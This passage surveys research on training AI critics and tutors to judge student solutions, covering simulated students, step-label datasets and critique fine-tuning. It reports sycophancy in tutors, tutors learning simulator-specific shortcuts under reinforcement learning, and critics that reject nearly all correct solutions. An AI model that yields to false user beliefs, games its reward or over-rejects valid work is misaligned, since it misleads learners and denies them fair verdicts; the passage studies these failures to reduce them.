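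In one TutorEval question, a student thinks an equation for invariant mass looks wrong because it doesn't match E = mc². According to the key points, the student is mistaken, E = mc² holds only for an object at rest, and the invariant mass equation reduces to it when the momentum is zero. A tutor replied that the two equations were consistent but didn't mention the condition of rest, and GPT-4 gave the reply 1.5 out of 3 for correctness. The tutor's verdict was right, so a TutorEval score measures the explanation as well as the verdict.

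GPT-4's grades correlated at 0.60 with human grades on individual questions. This fell to 0.57 without the key points, and to 0.47 with GPT-3.5 as the grader. GPT-4 was stricter than people, especially with other models. It gave one of the team's tutor models 50, compared with 68 from people, and its own answers 85, compared with 92. Comparisons between similar models are therefore more reliable than the absolute scores.

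The team marked 113 of the questions as misleading, meaning they contain a false assumption or have an overconfident tone. One asks whether the work done by a force is "simply" its integral along a segment, when only the component in the direction of the segment counts. These are the TutorEval questions most like a submission that needs judging.

To see which dialogues helped, Chevalier and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on samples of 10,000 science dialogues of different types.

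| Training sample | Misleading questions | Other questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong student | 20.1 | 47.2 | 43.8 |
| Weak student | 32.5 | 48.0 | 46.0 |
| GPT-3.5 dialogues | 25.8 | 46.8 | 43.9 |
| GPT-4 dialogues | 33.4 | 46.7 | 45.6 |
| Random sample | 30.3 | 47.9 | 45.8 |

Weak-student dialogues raised the score on misleading questions by 12.4 points over strong-student dialogues, but by only 0.8 points on the other questions. Chevalier and colleagues conclude that TutorChat helps reduce *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to give way to a user's stated belief when the evidence doesn't support it. This makes sense, since a tutor can learn to contradict students from dialogues in which they are often wrong, while dialogues with confident, knowledgeable students would mostly contain agreement.

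However, the strong and weak samples may differ in more than the student. Under the team's processing rules, GPT-4 dialogues with a strong student also train the model on the student's turns. Some of the gap could come from this difference in loss masking, since a model trained to write confident student statements may also become more likely to agree with them. The result also doesn't show whether weak-student data increases false alarms. Scores on the other questions held steady, but most of those questions ask for information rather than propose an answer that the tutor could wrongly reject.

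### User language models

Relabelling has its largest application outside education. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, took real conversations between people and ChatGPT and trained models to write the human side. They first had GPT-4o summarise what the user wanted from each conversation, without the details. If g is this summary and the conversation has K exchanges, with user messages u₁ to u_K and assistant messages a₁ to a_K, it gives K + 1 training examples:

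p(u₁ | g), p(u₂ | g, u₁, a₁), …, p(end | g, u₁, a₁, …, u_K, a_K).

The last example trains the model to end the conversation, because people usually leave once they have what they need. About 344,000 conversations gave just over a million examples. The larger of the two models trained on them, UserLM-8b, has 8 billion parameters.

Naous and colleagues compared UserLM-8b with ordinary assistants instructed to play a user, including by spreading information over several turns and making occasional typos. An AI-text detector gave real users' messages an average 90% likelihood of being human, compared with 80% for UserLM-8b's messages and 3% for GPT-4o's. In another test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it didn't know and asked for the answer. UserLM-8b stayed in the user's role 94% of the time. GPT-4o did so only 39% of the time and otherwise tried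 to answer its own question, which for a simulated student would mean solving the exercise for the teacher.

An assistant playing a student sounds like an assistant because developers train it by rewarding replies that are complete, well organised, cooperative and free of mistakes, while students are often brief, vague and wrong. A role-play prompt has to overcome these strong habits. Naous and colleagues found that larger assistants were not consistently better at playing users. Their own user models predicted human messages better when they started from a base model, which has no assistant training, than when they started from an assistant.

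Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, found traces of this inside a model. They had it reflect on each of 720 dialogues twice, once from the user's perspective and once from the assistant's, and recorded its activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. The average difference is a vector v that represents the user's role. During generation, they added it to the model's activations h with strength α:

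h′ = h + α‖h‖ v/‖v‖.

Adding the vector made requests shorter, less formal and less packed with information, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. The vector also pointed away from most of the measured assistant traits, such as being accommodating and cooperative, though only modestly.

Simulated users can make an assistant look better than it is. On 65 maths and coding tasks, GPT-4o as the assistant scored 74.6% when GPT-4o also played the user, and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues attribute the drop to more realistic behaviour. Some of it may simply be because UserLM-8b revealed only about 76% of the information in the task, compared with 85% for GPT-4o, and often added demands of its own. The tasks required the assistant to produce a solution, so the drop doesn't show how well it would have judged one.

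### How simulated students differ from real ones

*TeachLM* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on student turns makes a simulated student write more like a real one, bringing its talk time, questions per turn and words per turn closer to those of people talking to an AI system. A critic's training data also needs realistic errors, because the critic has to learn from them.

Jeong and colleagues compared messages from real students in maths tutoring with those from a 9-billion-parameter model instructed to act as a confused student. GPT-5 Mini labelled the messages by behaviour, and a message could show more than one.

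| Behaviour | Real students | Simulated students | Simulated, with α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 33.7% | 39.4% | 57.2% |
| Misunderstanding | 21.5% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
| Mistake | 9.7% | 12.7% | 24.7% |
| Clarification question | 37.1% | 75.1% | 73.2% |

The simulated students made mistakes slightly more often than real ones, but they rarely showed a misunderstanding, and they asked twice as many questions. Adding the user vector brought the rate of misunderstandings close to that of real students but raised the rate of mistakes to two and a half times the real students' rate. Making a simulated student wrong more often therefore does not necessarily make its errors resemble a person's.

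*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the errors more directly. Models predicted each student message in about 1,900 real maths dialogues between tutors and middle-school students, given the conversation before it. When the real student had made an error, another model checked whether the simulated message contained the same one. Prompted models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini, reproduced the error in 1% to 3% of cases, and small Llama models fine-tuned on the student turns did so in 5% to 8%. GPT-4.1 reached only 19% even when given a summary of the student's behaviour from the full dialogue, including the errors.

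These rates are low partly because the task is hard. Two students with the same history might make different errors, and Scarlatos and colleagues don't know how high a perfect simulator could score. The ways the models failed are more informative than the rates. Prompted models mostly gave correct answers, even where the real student did not. They also wrote too neatly and too much. One version of GPT-4.1 averaged eleven words per message, compared with about four for real students. The fine-tuned models wrote too little, with one averaging about two words, and wrote in much the same way for every student.

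Stronger models are not always better at imitating errors. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) compares generated bugs with real submissions and finds that bugs from GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 were closer to students' code than those from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also notes that a varied set of errors can still be unrepresentative of what students get wrong.

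Simulated students also recover too easily. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, gave models a wrong answer to defend and then one of three kinds of feedback. For the student who answered 2/6, targeted feedback would be to find a common denominator. Misaligned feedback would address a different misconception, for example by talking about multiplication, and generic feedback would only say that the answer is wrong. A faithful student should correct the answer after targeted feedback but usually not after the other two. If F_T, F_M and F_G are the shares of correct revisions after targeted, misaligned and generic feedback, the Selective Flip Score is

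SFS = F_T − ½(F_M + F_G).

A student scores 1 if it responds only to relevant feedback and 0 if it ignores the feedback's content. On a set of arithmetic problems, the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS corrected itself 96% of the time after targeted feedback, 94% after misaligned feedback and 93% after generic feedback, so it scored about 0.02. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored only 0.09. Models that were better at solving the problems had lower scores, which suggests that they solved the problem again once they learned that the answer was wrong.

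The prompt gave the models the wrong answer but not the misconception behind it, so they may have had no misconception to maintain. Do and colleagues partly addressed this by having models explain the wrong answer before receiving feedback. Several strong models gave explanations that fitted the misconception well, but then abandoned the misconception anyway. Fine-tuning on examples of selective behaviour helped much more, raising one 4-billion-parameter model's score by 0.56 on the arithmetic problems and by 0.25 on a set of real multiple-choice questions. However, the standard of selective revision comes from a definition of a faithful student, not from measuring how real students react to the same feedback.

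If the simulated errors are mostly slips, a critic trained on such dialogues gets little practice at finding the misconceptions behind real students' work and may miss them. If simulated students almost always get the right answer after feedback, the critic could also learn to approve every revised answer, just as a critic that sees only incorrect submissions can learn to reject everything. These are predictions, because the experiments compared simulators with students and did not train critics on both kinds of data.

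*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) similarly warns that tutors trained by reinforcement learning can learn shortcuts that work only on one simulator, and that a test with the same simulator will then reward those shortcuts.

The closest experiment is in chess. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator on the pooled records of many players and then specialised it to individual players. Its predicted move matched the player's real one 51% of the time, compared with 23% for a prompted GPT-5.4. They then used the simulator as the reward for training a tutor, which experts rated as more accurate than one trained with GPT-5.4 as the student. The quality of a simulated student can therefore affect a tutor's accuracy, although the experts rated coaching, not verdicts on submitted solutions.

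### MUSE

Another way to keep a simulated student in its role is to fix in advance what it will argue. *MUSE* (Cen and Sonkar, 2026) does this with 150 programming problems, each with three valid solutions (brute-force, intermediate and optimal). The student asks for help, proposes an idea based on one of these, and then submits the solution. A model writes the idea beforehand in two versions, one correct and one plausible but false, and the software chooses which to use. The student can't abandon the error halfway through, because only the tutor's replies depend on the conversation.

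In one conversation, the student has to find two numbers in a list that add up to a target and proposes checking every pair. This works, but the tutor, Llama 3.3 70B, calls it inefficient and hints at a faster method. Cen and Sonkar measured how often this happens with the Solution Support Rate:

SSR = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[aᵢ = zᵢ or aᵢ = general advice],

where zᵢ is the student's approach in conversation i, aᵢ is the approach the tutor's reply supports, and N is the number of conversations. The four models they tested supported the student's approach in only 28% to 59% of conversations.

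They then used MUSE to generate training data. A separate model, GPT-OSS 120B, wrote tutor replies that build on the student's approach, then introduce a better one once the student has finished. They made about 640 conversations from 120 problems and fine-tuned Gemma 4 12B on the tutor's turns. On the other 30 problems, the fine-tuned model's support rate rose from 51% to 61% when the student's idea was correct, and from 42% to 60% when it was false. The tutor also became more likely to suggest a better solution at the end. On a scale from −1 (always a worse solution) to 1 (always a better one), its score after correct ideas rose from 0.34 to 0.57, and to 0.94 when the prompt listed the three solutions during both training and testing. These gains may be somewhat overstated, since GPT-OSS 120B both wrote the training replies and classified the test replies.

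None of these scores measures verdict accuracy. A tutor that approves a false idea still counts as supportive if it stays with the student's approach. The final submissions are no use for training verdicts because all three solutions are valid, so a critic could approve every one and be right. The ideas behind the solutions are more promising because MUSE includes a labeled correct version and a labeled false version of each. A developer could use them to build a balanced set of examples in which the verdict can't be guessed from the problem or the approach. Someone would still have to check that the false ideas are actually false.

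### Resubmitting a model's own solutions

Resubmission avoids the problems of acting, because the model that wrote the solution was not playing a role. It also provides both correct and incorrect submissions without a special prompt. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trains models to judge solutions they wrote themselves, and reports that even small models became much more accurate at it. This is the best evidence that training on a model's own solutions improves its verdicts. The gain could come entirely from practice at judging, whichever turn contains the solution, so it doesn't show that the swap itself helps.

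A developer can leave incorrect messages in the model's own turn and mask their tokens from the loss, which has a similar effect to moving them to the user's turn. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025) does this while training a model to alternate between writing a solution and verifying it. The training data includes wrong solutions followed by a short explanation of the error and a corrected attempt. The label on the turn may still matter when the model is in use, since *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) reports that models flag their own wrong claims more readily when these appear under another role.

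Resubmitted solutions contain only the mistakes that models make when the goal is a correct answer. A current model will almost never add 1/2 and 1/4 and get 2/6, so training a critic only on its solutions may leave out the error that a ten-year-old is most likely to make.

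## Producing flawed solutions and labelling their errors

To train a critic, developers need many flawed solutions, each labelled with at least a verdict and ideally the first incorrect step. They can collect failed attempts from models or students, or insert errors into correct solutions. The source determines which errors the critic learns to recognise and how much work it takes to locate those errors.

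### Where flawed solutions come from

Sampling is the easiest way to get flawed solutions. A model attempts a problem many times and the developer keeps the failures, as the MathDial team did with GPT-3.5. The errors are genuine, but someone has to read the solutions to find them. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each attempt 79 hard physics questions. Of the 237 solutions, 83 ended in a wrong answer, and the team's physicists had time to mark only 174. Current models fail often only on problems this hard, so their errors include few ordinary homework slips.

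In *error insertion*, a person or a model adds an error to a correct solution and can record where the error is and why it is wrong. OpenAI trained its code critic, CriticGPT, on bugs that contractors had inserted. The Boston statics tests also used inserted errors.

The recorded label is sometimes wrong, because models often make a different change from the one requested. For *FindTheFlaws*, a collection of flawed solutions with expert labels, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to insert errors into expert solutions to university-level problems. After checking every solution by hand, they kept 95 of the 187 problems. The rest of a solution with an inserted error is also still expert work, whereas a confused student may choose an odd method at the start and make several related mistakes.

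Real student work shows which errors students make and how often. *Finding Common Mistakes In Modelling With Mathematical Formalisms Using LLMs* (Killich, Vehlken and colleagues, 2026) studies students' translations of sentences into logical formulas. For "Anna goes to the cinema, but Bob only goes if Celine does", the correct formula is A ∧ (B → C), which means that Anna goes and that if Bob goes, so does Celine. Students often write A ∧ (C → B), which reverses the condition.

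The dataset pairs 6,106 incorrect formulas with correct ones, but only 1,572 of the pairs are distinct, because many students make the same mistakes. A language model proposed rewriting rules, such as swapping the two sides of an implication, and a program checked which rules turned the incorrect formulas into the correct ones. Twenty-one groups of related rules explained 66% of the pairs. Each rule applies to a particular part of a formula, so it also locates the error. A developer could run the rules backwards to insert each kind of error into correct formulas as often as students make it.

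The method needs answers with a strict grammar, which handwritten algebra doesn't have. It also worked less well on a harder logic for describing how systems change over time, where all the rules together explained 36% of the pairs. Killich and colleagues caution that a common difference between formulas may not reflect a misconception, so a teacher still has to interpret it.

### FERMAT

*Can Vision-Language Models Evaluate Handwritten Math?* (Nath, Bathina and colleagues, 2025) presents FERMAT, the largest set of inserted errors in handwritten school mathematics. It is based on 609 solved problems from textbooks for grades 7 to 12 and from competitive exams. GPT-4o altered the correct solution to each problem after being given a type of change to make and three examples of it. Reviewers checked the altered solutions, and then 43 people copied them out with various pens and kinds of paper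 and photographed the pages, producing 2,244 solutions.

| Type of change | Solutions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | 611 | Copying 45 from the question as 54 |
| Conceptual | 609 | Finding the area instead of the perimeter |
| Notational | 255 | Writing + instead of × |
| Presentation | 429 | Giving a length in kilograms |
| Superficial | 340 | Renaming f(x) = x² as f(t) = t² |

The only correct submissions in FERMAT are the 340 with superficial changes. People wrote the solutions by hand, but the mistakes are not their own. Some labels also depend on convention, since FERMAT counts a solution as flawed if it contains a slip that a later step corrects or gives a fraction when the question asked for a decimal.

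Nath and colleagues tested nine models from 2024 that can read images. They scored the verdicts by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of flawed solutions that the model flags and the share of correct solutions that it passes, so guessing scores 0.5. GPT-4o scored highest from the photograph alone, at 0.65. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.67 when it first transcribed the page. The best score for locating the error was 45% from the photograph and 56% after transcription.

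The models were better at correcting solutions, with Gemini 1.5 Pro succeeding 77% of the time. This is probably because a model can solve the problem afresh and submit the new solution without finding the mistake. Poor reading of handwriting explains some of the failures to locate errors, since four of the models located roughly 40% of the errors in photographs but 59% to 66% in typed text. Telling GPT-4o which type of error to look for, with an example, raised its balanced accuracy only from 0.66 to 0.70. These results are out of date, judging by how well the 2026 models found planted errors in the Boston statics tests.

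### Labels from final answers and unit tests

The easiest way to label a solution is to check whether its final answer matches the known one, as Cobbe's team did for GSM8K. The main fault of this method is that it accepts solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning, and the team acknowledged these false positives. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a solution that sets up a wrong equation, solves it to get x = −827, and in the next line gives x = 73, the correct answer. In other cases, a wrong rule happens to give the right count over the range in the question. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) includes a solution that assumes three values of an unknown function and gets the right answer from them.

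In an early measurement, *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) tested a 62-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. Manual checks found incomplete or incorrect reasoning behind about 8% of its correct answers, rising to 30% on the hardest problems. The rate was also about 30% for correct answers that appeared only once in 256 attempts, on problems where the majority answer was wrong. A developer who searches many samples for a rare success on a hard problem will therefore collect more solutions that are labelled correct despite flawed reasoning.

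Yeadon and colleagues found a false step in 24 (16%) of the 154 physics solutions in which recent models reached the right answer. In 22 of these, the answer did not depend on the error, because the model repaired it, it concerned a side claim, or it was a numerical slip that left the answer unchanged. The main argument failed in only two solutions, about 1% of the 154. One of the two answered a question about whether adding a mute moves a violin's resonance frequency up or down. The model correctly answered "down", but its reason was that the amplitude decreases, which is a different quantity.

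The label error rate is therefore about 16% if the critic must find any false step, and about 1% if it only has to decide whether the main argument holds. Both figures could be too low, because the people who set the final labels knew the right answers and may have read those solutions less suspiciously.

Correct solutions can also be labelled wrong. Of the 99 physics questions the team examined closely, 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically defective. A solver with sound reasoning would fail such a question, and a critic trained on the label would learn to reject good solutions.

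These labelling errors distort tests as well as training. *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) examined 90 cases in which a step-by-step evaluator rejected a solution with the right final answer. Judged by the final answer alone, all 90 rejections were false alarms, but 44% of the flagged steps contained real errors.

For code, the equivalent label comes from *unit tests*, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare its output with the expected result. A failed test shows that the program is wrong, unless the test itself is faulty, but passing every test shows only that the program works on those inputs. Tests also don't identify the faulty line. Recchia and colleagues had GPT-4 insert subtle bugs into working programs and kept only the versions that failed a test. They had two programmers judge each solution, including working programs left unchanged.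 A computer scientist made the final decision on the 32 of 650 solutions where the programmers disagreed with each other or with the original label.

### Step marks from people

The best-known set of human step marks is PRM800K, which Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, built at OpenAI. People read solutions that a version of GPT-4 had written to competition problems and gave each step one of three marks:

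- *Positive* means that the step is correct, easy to verify and makes progress.
- *Neutral* means that it is correct and reasonable but makes no progress.
- *Negative* covers everything else.

In the main phase, labelers stopped marking a solution at the first negative step. They could see the final answer but no reference solution, so they wouldn't favour one way of solving the problem. Before starting, they had to agree with the researchers' marks at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions. The published training set has about 800,000 marks on 75,000 solutions.

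The team mostly chose solutions for labelling that its current verifier rated highly but that reached a wrong answer, because the verifier had to be wrong about at least one step in each. In a smaller experiment, a similar selection method was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing solutions at random.

A verifier trained on such marks scores each step and is called a *process reward model*. On recent science and mathematics exams, the solutions that Lightman and colleagues' model chose were right 73% of the time, compared with 64% for a verifier trained on final answers. The two had learned from different solutions, so the researchers also trained small verifiers on identical solutions and changed only the labels, which came from the large process reward model or from a check of the final answer. Step labels gave the best results, followed by the large model's labels for whole solutions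 and then by final-answer checks. The gap between the last two is direct evidence that labelling flawed solutions as correct because their final answers are right makes a verifier worse.

People often disagree about which step is the first wrong one. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a physics solution had an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step, or 64% if answers one step apart counted as agreement. They disagreed most about exploratory reasoning, in which the solver tries an idea and drops it. The team decided that a false claim made while exploring is an error but that abandoning an approach is not. In the main study, when the physicists and a debate between two AI models both identified a wrong step, it was the same step 51% of the time.

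Datasets also differ in what they count as an error. *LeanPRM* (2026) marks the first step that a solution fails to justify. ProcessBench, a widely used test of locating errors, counts a missing justification only if it affects the solution's validity. The *LeanPRM* verifier often flags an earlier step than ProcessBench does, and its developers suspect that this difference in convention is the main reason but haven't tested this.

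Its labels come from translating each step into Lean, a language in which a program can check proofs. This removes human disagreement but adds translation errors. One step correctly used the fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ, but was labelled "incorrect" because the Lean version referred to a library theorem in a form the software didn't accept.

### Monte Carlo step labels

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) introduced a way to label steps without people. After each step, a model finishes the solution many times, and a program counts how often the final answer is right. If the model writes N continuations from step t, aⱼ is the answer of continuation j, and a* is the reference answer, then the *soft label* is

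cₜ = (1/N) Σⱼ 1[aⱼ = a*].

The *hard label* is 1 if at least one continuation reaches a* and 0 if none does.

Take a problem from the PRM800K interface. The denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5, so what is the numerator? The answer is 14. Suppose a student makes a mistake in the last step, and a model writes eight continuations from each step, with these results:

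| Step | Continuations that reach 14 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The numerator is x and the denominator is 3x − 7 | 8 | 1.000 | 1 |
| x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 | 8 | 1.000 | 1 |
| 5x = 6x − 14 | 7 | 0.875 | 1 |
| x = 7 | 1 | 0.125 | 1 |

The last step is wrong, but one continuation substitutes 7 back in, finds that 7/14 is not 2/5, and recovers. That single success is enough for the step to get the hard label "correct". On a difficult problem, a correct step can be labelled "incorrect". If the model can finish the solution from that step only 10% of the time, there is a 0.9⁸, or about 43%, chance that all eight continuations fail and the step gets the wrong label.

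*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) notes that a second set of continuations could give a different count, and argues for training on the count itself instead of treating the ratio as exact. More continuations would reduce this random variation, but would also make the hard label more likely to approve a wrong step, since there are more chances to recover from it. A continuation that reaches the correct answer through bad reasoning would still count in the step's favour, because success depends on the final answer. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) also notes this limit.

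The method takes a lot of compute because every step needs its own continuations. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces the number of continuations by using binary search to find the first error. If no continuation from the middle step succeeds, the first error is probably in the first half. Otherwise, the search moves to the second half. A 16-step solution needs about four rounds of continuations instead of 16.

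Zhang, Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen group (2025) compared step labels from different sources in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They trained 7-billion-parameter verifiers and tested them on ProcessBench. The first two columns of results are for the benchmark's hardest problems, and the last averages an F1 score over all four of its problem sets. F1 here is the harmonic mean of the two kinds of accuracy, so it is low if either is low.

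| Labels | Training solutions | First error found | Correct solutions passed | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 4% | 95% | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo, the team's data | 860,000 | 12% | 54% | 40.1 |
| A language model as judge | 860,000 | 22% | 95% | 46.5 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 30% | 86% | 56.5 |

The comparison between the language model judge and the team's own Monte Carlo method is the fairest, because both labelled the same 860,000 solutions. The judge's labels produced a better verifier overall, and on the hardest problems the Monte Carlo verifier rejected nearly half of the correct solutions. The team attributes this to the Monte Carlo method measuring how likely a model is to succeed from a step, rather than whether the step is correct. On easy GSM8K problems, the Monte Carlo verifier scored 74, higher than the 68 for the verifier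 trained on human labels. This fits how the method works, since a model continuing from a step in an easy problem will usually finish correctly unless that step is wrong.

The Qwen team then kept only the solutions, about 40% of the data, for which the judge and the Monte Carlo labels agreed on where the error was. Training on this subset did about as well as training on all of the judge's labels.

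Stricter rules can make Monte Carlo labels more accurate. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) labels steps by comparing success rates with a threshold instead of accepting any single success. When people checked 450 of its step labels, they changed 46, about 10%.

### FindTheFlaws

FindTheFlaws covers more subjects than FERMAT and relies much more on experts. Recchia and colleagues built it to test whether a judge that rejects a flawed solution has found the real fault. It has five datasets:

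- *Modified TheoremQA* contains the 95 corrupted solutions to mathematics and science problems, along with the correct originals. In four cases, the corrupted version still reached the right answer.
- *GPQA Diamond Plus* has a correct and a deceptive solution to each of 191 graduate-level science questions. GPT-4 drafted the deceptive solutions. Experts, most of them with doctorates, revised most of these so that they had a clear first error but could fool a non-expert with internet access.
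- *Adversarial MedQA* uses GPT-4's own answers to 319 medical questions, 80% of them wrong. Two clinicians assessed each answer, taking a median of 29 minutes per question. For 97 questions, neither clinician chose the official answer, so the team set those aside.
- *Python650* pairs programs with arguments that they are correct or incorrect. Half of the programs have an inserted bug that GPT-4 had failed to notice.
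- *CELS* has arguments by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for both possible answers to questions on law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. At least two experts checked each sentence. In surgery, only one of the two found a problem in 20% of the sentences, and the team labelled these ambiguous.

The conference version, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), tested models up to OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, both from 2025. The verdict score is again called F1, but here it combines the share of correct solutions that a model passes with the share of passed solutions that are correct. The error score is the percentage of flawed items for which the model named the same fault as the expert, as judged by another model. The CELS scores are for single sentences, and the Python650 scores are for judging the arguments about the programs.

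| Dataset | Best verdict score | Best error score | Comparison for the error score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | 0.87 | 87% | 91% |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | 0.80 | 69% | 79% |
| Adversarial MedQA | 0.94 | 80% | 34% |
| Python650 arguments | 0.97 | 77% | 60% |
| CELS law | 0.90 | 82% | 59% |
| CELS Lojban | 0.90 | 87% | 87% |
| CELS surgery | 0.94 | 82% | 85% |

The comparison in the first two rows is with o3 when it could see both the correct and the flawed solution, and in the other rows it is with human experts. In medicine, the models' large lead is over clinicians working alone, and several working together might have done better.

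Models that judged correctness well didn't always identify errors well. On GPQA Diamond Plus, GPT-4o judged correctness about as well as Claude Opus 4 but was worse at naming the error. The hardest task was to find the fault in arguments that reach the right verdict about a Python program through faulty reasoning. The best model identified the fault in 40% of these arguments, and a human expert did so in 26%. Such arguments are common. Programmers found problems in half of the GPT-4 arguments that had the right conclusion. A developer who keeps a model's critiques because their verdicts match the label would therefore keep many bad explanations.

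Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that inserted flaws are partly artificial and may differ from those in the work of a model trying to deceive.

### Including correct submissions

As with the tutoring data, a critic trained only on flawed submissions learns to reject everything, and a smaller imbalance biases it less strongly toward rejection. FERMAT has 5.6 flawed solutions for every correct one. A critic that learned this ratio would need evidence favouring correctness by more than 5.6 to 1 to rate a solution as more likely correct than flawed.

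The imbalance also hides over-flagging when a test measures plain accuracy. A program that flagged every solution in FERMAT would be right 85% of the time. GPT-4o-mini had the highest plain accuracy of the nine models, 78%, but a balanced accuracy of only 0.55, because it flagged so many correct solutions. GPT-4o flagged fewer solutions and had a better balanced accuracy, but its plain accuracy was 51%. A more recent model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, flagged 94.5% of the physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues collected. It caught 97% of the flawed ones but passed only 8% of the correct ones, so a student would learn almost nothing from its verdict.

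PRM800K is also imbalanced, with only 13% of the solutions in its main phase ending correctly, because the team looked for convincing wrong ones. This matters less for a verifier that scores steps, since 74% of the labelled steps are correct. But Lightman and colleagues considered the set unsuitable on its own for training a verifier of whole solutions, so they sampled 100 new solutions per problem to train one.

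Even with equal numbers of correct and flawed solutions, a critic can learn to predict the verdict from something other than the reasoning. In Python650, people wrote the correct half of the programs and GPT-4 edited the flawed half, so a critic trained on them could learn to recognise GPT-4's editing instead of bugs. The two halves also use different problems, so the critic could memorise which problems go with which verdict. GPQA Diamond Plus avoids this second shortcut by including both a correct and a flawed solution to the same question.

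In FERMAT, GPT-4o also made superficial changes to solutions that left them correct. These examples help prevent a critic from treating signs of GPT-4o's editing as evidence of an error. A developer could pair every inserted error with a harmless edit of the same solution by the same model, so that the critic has to check the mathematics to tell them apart.

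## Supervised training on written critiques

Labels provide the correct verdict for each submission, and sometimes the step where the first error occurs, but no explanation for a critic to learn from. The most direct way to train a critic to explain errors is to fine-tune it to reproduce written critiques. A *teacher model* usually writes these critiques, because human experts are slow and expensive.

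### The training objective

If x is the problem, y the submission and c the critique, training maximises

log p(c | x, y),

summed over all the examples. Ordinary imitation maximises log p(s | x) instead, where s is a solution to copy. For the space-station problem, imitation trains the model to write the reference solution, while critique training trains it to explain the student's mistake in step 6. In one recent version for models that use tools, *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026), only the teacher's critique and the tokens that end it count towards the loss.

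The model can still solve problems after this training. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) uses the same objective and switches one model between solving and critiquing by changing the prompt.

The objective gives the verdict very little weight. In a 600-token critique, the final "right" or "wrong" may be a single token, so a critic can lower its loss a lot by learning the usual layout and phrasing of critiques, without judging any better. *SCOPE* (2026), on critics for code, therefore uses supervised training to teach the model what kind of critique to write, then reinforcement learning to teach it which critiques help.

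### Digital Socrates

In *Digital Socrates*, Gu, Tafjord and Clark (2023) trained an early open critic on critiques written by GPT-4. The submissions were explanations that language models gave for their answers to multiple-choice questions about school science and common sense. Each critique states the main flaw, assigns it to one of eight categories such as "incorrect information", makes a general and a specific suggestion, and scores the explanation from 0 to 5.

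Annotators rated some of the critiques, and the researchers dropped the ones they rated poor. The researchers also limited critiques that found no flaw to half of the examples. Training started with 2,032 unchecked critiques, moved on to 1,640 approved by crowdworkers, and ended with 198 that the researchers had reviewed and rewritten where necessary.

On 270 new questions, crowdworkers rated 92% of GPT-4's critiques as good, compared with 82% for a trained critic with 13 billion parameters and 75% for one with 7 billion. The small critics therefore learned much of the skill of their teacher, GPT-4. They chose the same category of flaw as the annotators slightly more often than GPT-4 did (84% against 81%), and the team suggests the human-checked examples may be the reason. But the data included the correct answer to each question, so the critics did not have to work out for themselves whether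 an answer was right.

A critique can also look good but give a doubtful reason. In one example, the question is what best describes the heat and noise from a lawnmower engine, and the correct choice is "an increase in entropy". GPT-3.5's answer was "mechanical advantage", with the explanation that the heat and noise result from converting the fuel's energy into mechanical energy. The 13-billion-parameter critic labeled this explanation false on the grounds that the noise comes from vibration and the heat from friction and combustion. Gu and colleagues present the critique as accurate, but the explanation it rejects is roughly true, and the critique never mentions entropy.

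### SCRIT

A critic trained on GPT-4's critiques needs GPT-4, and the strongest models have no stronger teacher. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, therefore had a model write its own training critiques with help that it would not get later. Their method, SCRIT, works as follows with Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024:

1. Seven models each solve a large set of mathematics problems, and Qwen sorts the solutions into correct and incorrect by final answer. The team keeps only problems with at least one of each.
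2. For each submission, the software randomly picks a different solution with the correct answer as the reference.
3. Qwen analyses the reference, noting its main ideas and likely pitfalls. It then checks the submission step by step until it finds an error, gives a verdict and the first-error step, and writes a correction that keeps the steps before the error.
4. Qwen reads the problem and the correction again, without the reference. If it finds any error in the correction, the team discards the critique.
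5. The team fine-tunes Qwen to write the critique from the problem and the submission alone. The reference and the analysis of it are gone.

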